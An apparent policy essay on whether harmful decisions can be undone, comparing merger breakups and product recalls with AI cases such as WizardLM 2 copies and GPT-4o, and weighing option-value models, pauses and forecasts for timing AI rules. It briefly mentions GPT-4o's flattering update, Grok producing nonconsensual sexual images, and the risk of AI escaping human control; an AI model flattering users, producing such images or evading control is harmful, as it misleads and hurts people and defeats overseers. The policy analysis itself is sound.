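| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026. It had matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, 64 days after that model came out. By December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

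Suppose a hosted model has a dangerous new ability and an open model will match it in 93 days. If a regulator takes ten days to order the company to withdraw its model, as quickly as the Garante acted in 2023, the order keeps the ability from the public for up to 83 days. Ofcom's investigation of X had lasted 275 days by mid-October without a finding. At that speed, the open model would have been available for about six months before the regulator reached a decision.

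The gap is an average across many abilities, and a particular one may take longer to spread. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so a developer that keeps a dangerous model private may gain more time than his figures suggest.

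Withdrawing a hosted model can be worthwhile even after open models match its abilities. Software for undressing people in photographs existed before Grok's image editor, but people had to look for it. X gave an enormous audience the feature and an easy way to publish the results. If most of the harm comes from how many people use a product, switching it off prevents much of that harm. Withdrawal achieves far less when the harm comes from a few determined people, such as professional hackers, because they are the most likely to find and run another model.

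### Powers to withdraw or recall AI

The European Union has the most explicit powers. Under its AI Act, which treats general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, separately from AI systems built for particular uses, the European Commission can formally request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first evaluate the model and discuss voluntary commitments with the developer. If the developer refuses the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the Commission is not publicly known to have used them to withdraw a model.

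National authorities have similar powers over AI systems. If an authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days or sooner. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of a system, which is practical for hosted software. An authority could order the developer of an open-weight model to stop distributing it, but the definition provides no way to disable copies people have already downloaded.

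The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments adopted that summer delayed them for many systems and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market when their duties start are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. An authority that wants to recall an older system may therefore have few of these duties to enforce against it.

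The same amendments banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the starting date as 2 December 2026, almost a year after the first reports about Grok. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule. The Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess the risks of their services, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. The Commission was still investigating X over this when the new ban took effect. Vergnolle is right that a new rule does little if nobody enforces the existing ones. But under the ban, officials no longer have to prove that X misjudged a risk before acting against the tool itself.

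To withdraw AI systems, U.S. federal officials mostly rely on laws written for other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, including one that runs on AI, and NHTSA has similar authority over cars. The FTC covers a much wider range of products, but it must show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively, or persuade it to settle. Since May 2026, the FTC has also been able to act against platforms that fail to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but removing the image does not affect the software that made it. The federal government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

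States have moved faster on sexual images. Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The ban applies from 1 August 2026, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI failed to block the law. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over Grok's safeguards, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026). A judge in such a case can order a company to change or stop a service in the state, though that may take years.

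| Power | Who has it | In force from | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | European Commission | August 2026 | None publicly known |
| Withdraw or recall a risky AI system | National authorities in the EU | August 2026, with most high-risk duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | None publicly known |
| Require deletion of a model after a violation | FTC | Before 2021, under older laws | Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid |
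| Fine tools that make sexual images without consent | Minnesota | August 2026 | No fine publicly known |

California came closest to a general shutdown rule for AI. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only the copies a developer still controlled.

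## What the successful reversals had in common

Microsoft could delete WizardLM 2 from its own pages within hours, but it did not control the copies. Control over what was being undone also mattered in the older cases, as did several other conditions. The table compares the main cases. Time is counted from the original deal for mergers and conversions, from the 1956 settlement for the Bell System, from the first serious warning for products, and from release for WizardLM 2. The last three columns show how each case did on the tests of execution, restoration and interim harm.

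| Case | Time to order or settlement | Time from then to completion | Integration or spread | Interim protection | Successor or substitute | Carried out? | Earlier state restored? | Interim harm repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | 7 years | 10 years | High | None | Apco, an inexperienced buyer | Yes | Not in California | No |
| Bell System | 26 years | 16 months | High, but with clear divisions | None | AT&T's own shareholders | Yes | Competition in long distance and equipment | Only through private suits |
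| Evanston | 7 years | No sale ordered | High | None | None chosen | Conduct rules only | No | No |
| St. Luke's, Ohio | 2 years | 4 years | Low | Agreement, then injunction | The hospital itself | Yes | For a few years | No |
| Freedom Innovations | 2 years | 1 year | Low | Agreement after 3 months | Proteor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blue Cross of Missouri | 4 years | 2 years | High | None | A new foundation | Yes | The money, but not the nonprofit insurer | No |
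| Giphy | 18 months | 19 months | Low | Order within a month | Shutterstock | Yes | Except its advertising business | No |
| Manus | 4 months | 4 months | Low | None known | Founders and earlier investors | Yes | Independence, but not the earlier ownership | Not publicly known |
| Takata | 11 years | Unfinished after 11 years | Over 40 million vehicles | Warnings not to drive some cars | Safer inflators | About 88% | In repaired cars | Partly |
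| Leaded petrol | 48 years | 22 years | Most cars | None | Unleaded petrol | Yes | Not in soil or people | No |
| WizardLM 2 | Hours | Never | Unknown number of copies | None | Other models | Only on Microsoft's pages | No | No harm publicly known |

Companies eventually carried out most of these orders and settlements, but doing so restored the earlier state less often. Hardly anyone received compensation for the harm done in the meantime.

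### Six conditions and their exceptions

Acting early, or keeping the businesses apart, helped most clearly in the Freedom Innovations case. But a late challenge can also succeed. In 2007 Magnesium Elektron bought Revere, its only competitor in making magnesium plates for photoengraving. The deal was too small to report, and the FTC challenged it more than five years later. Magnesium Elektron then had to transfer Revere's technology, product specifications, customer lists and manuals to a new owner. Both businesses were still making the plates when Kwoka and Valletti described the case in 2021. They also cite a database of 47 American actions against completed mergers since 2006, only three of which began more than three years after the merger.

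The Bell System had the clearest dividing lines, since its 22 local companies were already separate corporations. American Tobacco, which the Supreme Court ordered dissolved in 1911, was much more unified and bought its tobacco leaf centrally, yet it split into three companies within eight months. A company can also blur these lines on purpose. Kwoka and Valletti mention suspicions that General Motors combined the assembly work of its five car divisions partly to make a breakup harder, and that Facebook had a similar motive for integrating Instagram and WhatsApp.

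Manus's founders and earlier investors were willing and able to take it over. The Bell breakup succeeded without a buyer because AT&T gave shares in the separated companies to its own shareholders. When a sale is necessary, even a willing buyer may struggle. The FTC (2017) found that accounting, personnel and computer systems were harder to transfer than buyers or its own staff had expected, and that buyers were often slow to report problems. But a change of owner does not have to hurt a business. In most of the cases that Dong and colleagues examined, supermarkets that changed hands for reasons other than a divestiture order performed about as well afterward.

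Refiners could replace leaded petrol with unleaded, so drivers could keep their cars. OpenAI also had a substitute for GPT-4o, but some users rejected it.

A decision is also easier to reverse if someone can trace each unit of the technology. Tesla could send its Autopilot update to nearly every affected car. Nobody could trace each gallon of leaded petrol, but the EPA could regulate the refiners.

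Beijing had leverage over Manus's founders, Tencent, and Meta's Chinese advertisers, which probably made the Manus order easier to enforce. The Supreme Court had full authority over El Paso, but the divestiture still took ten years.

None of the six conditions is necessary, and none is enough on its own. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table has only 11 cases, so the comparison can show that a supposed rule has exceptions but cannot measure how much each condition contributes.

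### Which decisions end where

| Kind of decision | Restored, at least partly | Compensated | Regulated from then on | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | El Paso, Freedom, the Ohio and Idaho medical mergers, Giphy, Manus | – | Evanston, Phoebe Putney | Instagram and WhatsApp, so far |
| Monopoly not attributed to an illegal merger | Bell System | – | Microsoft, Google search, Google's ad exchange | – |
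| Nonprofit conversion or sale | Four Caritas hospitals | Blue Cross plans in six states | OpenAI, Mission Hospital | – |
| Physical product | Takata's airbags, leaded petrol | – | Autopilot | – |
| AI model or feature | GPT-4o's flattering update | – | ChatGPT in Italy, Grok | Copies of WizardLM 2 |

This comparison excludes private damages suits. Merger cases are the most likely to end in restoration, because a court can at least try to recreate the company that disappeared. Conversions more often end in compensation, because much of what the public lost was money, and shares can be transferred to a foundation without disrupting service to patients or policyholders.

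Technology platforms usually end up under conduct rules. Even Kwoka and Valletti, who want more breakups, would not split a core platform such as Facebook's social network. People join the network their friends use, so after a period of competition one piece would probably become dominant. Kwoka and Valletti would instead separate the other businesses a platform company has bought or built.

Conduct rules have a mixed record. When Ticketmaster merged with Live Nation in 2010, it agreed not to withhold Live Nation's concerts from customers who used another ticketing company. Kwoka and Valletti report that Ticketmaster took this to mean only that it could not withhold every concert, continued to withhold some, and avoided any penalty for nine years. Results were better at British Telecom, which agreed in 2005 to run its local network as a separate division, Openreach, with its own board. Competitors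 then invested in their own equipment, and customers benefited, but British Telecom still owned Openreach, and critics thought the arrangement continued to favour the parent company.

### The cases that are missing

Most of these cases are famous, and choices by agencies and companies helped determine which disputes reached a final court order. Agencies tend to sue when they think they can win, which makes reversals look easier than they are. But a company with little to lose may sell the business quietly, while one with a lot at stake will fight for years, so the well-known court cases may exaggerate the difficulty. We don't know which effect is larger. Manus is also unusual; China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls it "a rare unwinding of a high-profile, cross-border technology deal".

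These cases leave out harmful decisions that nobody challenged. According to Kwoka and Valletti, the five largest American technology companies bought about 900 others in the two decades to 2021, and competition authorities never examined roughly 97 percent of those deals. Many were probably harmless. Mergers that pass review can still be disputed later. Patel (2020) points out in *Merger Breakups* that the agencies had reviewed and cleared nearly every technology merger that people now want to undo.

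Kidney dialysis provides better evidence that unexamined mergers can do harm. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes a study of American dialysis companies, which found that exempting a merger from notification made enforcement about 90 percent less likely. Where exempt acquisitions concentrated ownership, more patients were hospitalized and more died, and a later divestiture could not reverse those deaths even if it restored a competitor.

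A success rate that leaves out unchallenged mergers can overstate how often agencies undo harmful ones. In Kwoka and Valletti's study of completed mergers, the divested assets survived in at most 56 percent of cases. If agencies challenged one harmful merger in ten (an invented figure) and every surviving asset fully restored competition, they would undo fewer than six harmful mergers in a hundred.

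### Does the threat of reversal deter harmful deals?

The possibility of reversal might also prevent harmful decisions that never appear in a list of cases. A change in the American notification rules offers a way to test this. In 2001 the main threshold for reporting a deal rose from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019). Notifications fell by about 70 percent, but the agencies could still sue to undo the newly exempt deals.

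*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares mergers between competitors with other mergers before and after the 2001 change in reporting rules. The two groups followed similar trends during the 1990s. After 2001, investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply compared with the others. Deals still large enough to report showed no such difference, so a general merger boom cannot explain the result. Companies seem to have feared a later challenge much less than an advance review.

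Part of the reason is that the agencies might never hear about an unreported deal. In a later paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that the number of deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50 percent after 2001 relative to deals with published prices. Law firms had warned clients that announcing a deal could attract officials' attention. So some companies took the threat of a later challenge seriously enough to hide the terms, but still merged. The threat may be more likely to deter deals too prominent to hide.

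Other research suggests that enforcement deters companies when it is likely to affect them. *The Deterrence Effects of US Merger Policy Instruments* (Clougherty and Seldeslachts, 2013) found that only one of the measures it examined, the likelihood that an investigation would end in a remedy or a prohibition, had a robust deterrent effect. In a Dutch survey described by VoxEU, competition lawyers estimated that merger control led companies to abandon 7.5 proposals a year and change another 15. The authority took about three enforcement actions a year, which works out to roughly 7.5 deals abandoned or changed for each action. However, lawyers who sell advice on mergers may overestimate the influence of merger control. In 1992, the economist Espen Eckbo compared American mergers with those in Canada, where the law had long restrained few deals, and concluded that there was little for merger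 law to deter.

These studies mostly concern review before a deal closes. None isolates the effect of fearing that a deal will be undone years later. Wollmann's results suggest that this fear is a poor substitute for advance review, at least for small mergers.

### Separating scale from the other causes

The size of a company predicts little about how long a separation takes. Kwoka and Valletti cite a study by the consulting firm Bain of about 40 large voluntary divestitures, which typically took 12 to 18 months and cost about 1 percent of revenue. AT&T, with around a million employees, took 16 months. Most of El Paso's ten years therefore probably went on legal disputes rather than on dividing the business. The number of products recalled is not decisive either, since Tesla's Autopilot recall reached a far larger share of cars than its much smaller recall for a loose trim panel.

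Delay and integration usually increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. The hospital mergers in Evanston and Toledo come closest to a fair comparison because the FTC handled both under the same law. The FTC would not separate the Evanston hospitals after seven years of integration, while the Toledo hospital, which had stayed operationally separate, became independent about six years after its merger. This suggests that integration mattered more than delay. But the FTC ordered the Toledo divestiture after only two years, and by then it may also have lost confidence in the Evanston remedy.

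Delay also does not explain every failed divestiture. In the thesis behind his 1969 study, Elzinga rated the relief in 29 of 39 cases as deficient or unsuccessful before accounting for how long it took. Faster action would not have helped if the order covered too little or the buyer was weak. Still, some of those orders may have been weak because the business had deteriorated during the wait.

The influence of political power is the least clear. Baxter pursued the AT&T case over the objections of cabinet members, and another official might have dropped it. China's order against Manus took effect without a public hearing, but Manus also had eager successors, so the order's speed does not show what political pressure alone achieved. Constantin reported that Judge Brinkema and the European Commission disagreed about breaking up the same Google business. The size of the business cannot explain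 their disagreement, but differences in law, evidence or views of the risks could.

Scale makes the clearest difference when it increases the number of people who have to cooperate. AT&T's board could carry out the breakup for the whole company, but Takata's recall depended on suppliers, carmakers, dealers and millions of owners. A carmaker could do everything the law required and still fail to get a car repaired.

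## What irreversibility implies for the timing of AI rules

A regulator deciding whether to allow a product's release often cannot tell how many people would have to cooperate to withdraw it later. The chance that it may take millions is a reason to act before the release, but that is also when the regulator knows least about the product. Economists have found a way to calculate the value of waiting in this version of Collingridge's dilemma.

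### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered choices such as whether to preserve a redwood forest or log it. An owner who preserves the forest this year can still log it next year, but nobody can restore an ancient forest after logging it. If people will know more next year about what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has a value, now called option value, that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to account for the loss of that choice, even if the owner does not mind taking risks. In the same year the French economist Claude Henry showed that treating the average of the possible outcomes as certain biases a decision towards the irreversible step.

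Waiting has this value only if the step is hard to undo, useful information will arrive in time, and the decision maker can act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, cites a warning from the business literature that a series of decisions is a true option only if someone has a credible right to act later, limited losses and a meaningful decision still to make. A regulator gains little from imposing a waiting period if it would never block a product afterward.

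### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model. If the model is harmless, the public gains 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case the public still gains 10 in the first period but loses 100 in the second. If nobody can undo the release, it is worth

10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) = −2.

If the regulator waits one period and learns during it whether the model is harmful, it can allow a harmless model and block a harmful one. The public loses the first period's gain, but waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

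In this example, an ordinary test of whether release has a positive expected value would at least have ruled out releasing the model immediately. At a lower risk, the test can approve immediate release even though waiting is better. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value is 20 − 110p for releasing now and 10 − 10p for waiting. At 15 percent, releasing now is worth 3.5, so it passes the test, but waiting is worth 8.5. The test can lead to the same mistake at any risk between 10 and about 18 percent.

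Suppose the regulator can withdraw the model at a cost of c before it does any damage. With the original 20 percent risk, an immediate release is worth 18 − 0.2c, which beats waiting as long as c is below 50. The cost was low when OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but no payment would have recovered all the copies of WizardLM 2.

The answer also changes if people can discover the harm only by using the model. The regulator then learns nothing by waiting. Releasing the model in the second period would be worth −12, so the regulator would never allow it, and waiting is worth 0. A trial at one-tenth of full scale is worth more, even if nobody can undo it. It yields 1 in the first period. If the model is harmless, the company expands to full scale and the public gains 10. If it is harmful, the trial continues and the public loses 10. The trial is therefore worth 1 +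 8 − 2 = 7.

| Choice | How the truth comes out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Full release that nobody can undo | Too late to matter | −2 |
| Waiting | With time | 8 |
| Full release that can be undone | Before the second period | 18 − 0.2c |
| Waiting | Only through use | 0 |
| Small trial that nobody can undo | Through use | 7 |

If the truth would come out without a trial, the trial is still worth 7, which is 1 less than waiting. So the case for a trial depends on whether people would learn something from using the technology that they would not learn from waiting and laboratory tests. Economists who have modelled AI regulation make different assumptions about this.

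### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it would then suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some would be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that students were worse off.

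Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely. When damages are large, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it after a disaster.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if the technology is going to cause one, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

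In this model, adoption should be slow at first and faster later. The numerical example assumes that the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. The model implies that even the safest sector should wait about 18 years before starting. If no disaster has occurred by year 40, the probability of one has fallen to about 3 percent.

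If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take longer still, almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption because it increases the damage the technology could do, and because a few years' delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This does not hold when damages are small.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax each sector's use of the technology according to the harm it might do to others. If the government lacked the information to set those taxes, it could temporarily ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors and allow it in the others.

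These dates are a poor guide to policy, since hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years. The model leaves out foreign competition, and in it society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, that preventing misuse could justify faster adoption, and that nobody knows the right values for the main quantities. Their more useful result is that adoption should be slowest where switching back is hardest.

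### Newer models of learning and racing

The economist Joshua Gans makes the opposite assumption about learning. In the model that Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, revised in January 2025, harm can appear only when people use a technology. If a share I of the economy uses it and no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ].

A risk of 20 percent falls to 11 percent if half the economy uses the technology safely, and stays at 20 percent if nobody uses it. Gans concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. He also finds that governments may do better by improving the leading technology until its benefits exceed its possible harm than by funding research on an alternative.

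Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and changes as new information arrives. They prove that this limit gives the public the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. If the company goes slower than the limit, the public does at least as well as if the regulator had set the pace directly. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The proof does not establish how high the limit should be or how to enforce it.

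Time can also make a technology safer, if researchers use it well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator that promises to cap both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take a lab at least 17 months, even if it used all its computing power for safety research. The lab would have 30 months, because development would take 18 at full speed and the regulator allows a delay of 12. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

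The delay is less of a sacrifice than it looks because computing power keeps growing. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research or for customers.

Competition is a further problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also from 2026, Gan compares three competing labs with labs that follow a common rule on how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. The competing labs get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Labs under the common rule take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 percent. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the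 common rule. Several of these figures, including the 75 percent, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a slowdown, and they are not forecasts.

### The case against early rules

Opponents of early rules can point out that past warnings have often been premature. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Koh and Sanguanmoo are sympathetic to speed limits, but in hindsight they think the letter came too early, because later models had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. If Gans is right about learning, people would have learned nothing from a pause.

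Early rules can also go out of date quickly. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which a regulator chose the rules before a new AI model was released. After 43 to 53 percent of releases, those rules were no longer the best ones.

Delay also has victims, even if nobody can name them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it lengthens the average life when

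(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. When he allows for safety research that gradually reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Both very fast and very slow safety research favour an earlier launch, because in one case the risk soon falls and in the other waiting achieves little.

Rules can be hard to reverse too. Companies that have paid to comply may want to keep a rule that burdens new competitors, and an agency that enforces it may resist losing the work. The argument from option value then applies to the government as well, so a legislature that cannot easily repeal a law should be slower to pass it while still learning.

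Markets may correct some mistakes without any rule. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), law professor Frank Easterbrook argued that judges should prefer wrongly allowing a practice to wrongly condemning one. If a court wrongly allows a monopolist's conduct, high prices attract competitors who eventually weaken the monopoly. But if it wrongly condemns a useful practice, other courts follow the precedent, and the public may lose the benefits for good. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an unreliable chatbot will lose customers, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flattering without being ordered to.

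### How strong are these objections?

Events since 2023 are only weak evidence against caution. In the worked example, the model is harmless four times out of five, and waiting is still the better choice if people will learn in time whether it is harmful. But regulators should lower their estimates of risk when one model after another proves safe, and a rule that cannot change with those estimates will become too strict. This supports adaptive limits, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and hiring experts before anyone agrees on the rules, which the essay *Radical Optionality* recommends.

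The harm from delay that Bostrom describes is important, but his figure of 97 percent for acceptable risk depends on an enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. He also counts only people alive now, leaving out the future generations who would never exist after a catastrophe. Under many of his assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That advice is compatible with a rule that covers only the last, irreversible step, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

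The evidence on repeal is mixed. The EU postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect, so an industry that objects strongly can get a rule loosened. A bad law that industry leaders like may last much longer. Still, a legislature always has the power to repeal a law, while no government can recall every copy of an open-weight model.

Easterbrook was writing about monopoly, where overcharged customers can go elsewhere. The children who breathed lead from petrol were not Ethyl's customers, and for half a century competition did not protect them. In AI, competition may increase the danger. In Gan's model, the contest to be first accounts for most of the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule, at least when the risk at full speed is 75 percent.

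Liability, which Gans prefers, makes companies consider people other than their customers. It works best when victims can prove what caused their injury and the company can pay. It would not deter a company from taking a small risk of a disaster that would cost far more than the company is worth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough without regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

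The case for early rules is therefore strongest for the few steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's parameters. It is much weaker for an ordinary update to a hosted chatbot, because the company can withdraw the update and the EU can now order it to do so.

### What existing rules keep reversible

| Measure | What it keeps possible | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
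| Notice before release | An objection before people have copies | Law for the largest models, without a waiting period | Law, but a report on release day is enough | Similar law due in January 2027 |
| Staged release | Withdrawal while few people depend on a model | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Conditions on a nonprofit's restructuring | A later claim on charitable assets | Left to member states | Charity law | Charity law |
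| Separation of an acquired AI company | A sale of the business | Merger law, case by case | Federal merger law, case by case | Federal merger law, case by case |
| Delayed release of parameters | Withdrawal after testing by users | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a very large general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing a threshold for training computation, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and, by the time they release a new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

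None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. American merger notification works largely because the companies must also wait before closing. Notice on release day may be enough for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight one. Congress may override some state rules. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states have led on AI regulation so far and that politicians in Washington are arguing about whether to let them continue.

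A staged release resembles the small trial in the worked example. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model this way in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November, after looking for signs of misuse. A developer today could offer a model on its own servers for several months and publish the parameters only if no serious problem appeared. The delay would hold back outside researchers and achieve less if another developer published a similar model in the meantime.

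Gan's work also contains an argument for openness. In the model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan admits that real labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Labs could share findings with each other without giving everyone the parameters of a finished model.

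Conditions on nonprofit restructurings depend on charity law, which was not written for AI. California requires a nonprofit to notify the attorney general before it sells substantially all of its assets, and New York requires approval from the attorney general or a court. The Blue Cross cases suggest that a state should decide what the charity is owed as soon as staff and technology first move into a for-profit subsidiary, while the charity still owns most of the business. OpenAI made that move six years before the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on its restructuring.

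EU law already forbids companies to close a merger above certain thresholds until the Commission approves it. The largest digital platforms must also tell the Commission about smaller technology purchases, but they do not have to wait for approval. A law could require any large AI company to run any start-up it buys as a separate business for the first year. Manus and Giphy both suggest that this would make it easier to sell the start-up later. Such a law would not cover deals like Microsoft's in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models without buying the company.

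### Voluntary pauses

On 29 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to reduce some risks but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving fast.

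Anthropic went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a five-part law that included independent evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. He rejected a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced models before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for the proposed law.

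Several forecasters used the AI Futures Project's models to estimate how much time such measures would gain.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
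| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days before superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for research on capabilities | About a year before very rapid AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

The training delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The waiting periods also have a limited effect because researchers would continue to work with the previous model, which is only slightly worse (Gould and Bostock, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The cap would affect capabilities research more directly, but Larsen and Dean doubt that a year would be enough to prevent AI from escaping human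 control (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026).

All these estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so they do not confirm one another. They are compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose much of its lead with almost no change in when dangerous AI arrives.

The number of days gained may also be the wrong measure of this delay. If someone stole the parameters of Anthropic's next model, the company could not get them back. Six weeks of security work before the model exists might prevent the theft, even if other companies reached the same capabilities on schedule. But outsiders have no good way to check how Anthropic uses the time, and no law requires its competitors to take the same precaution.
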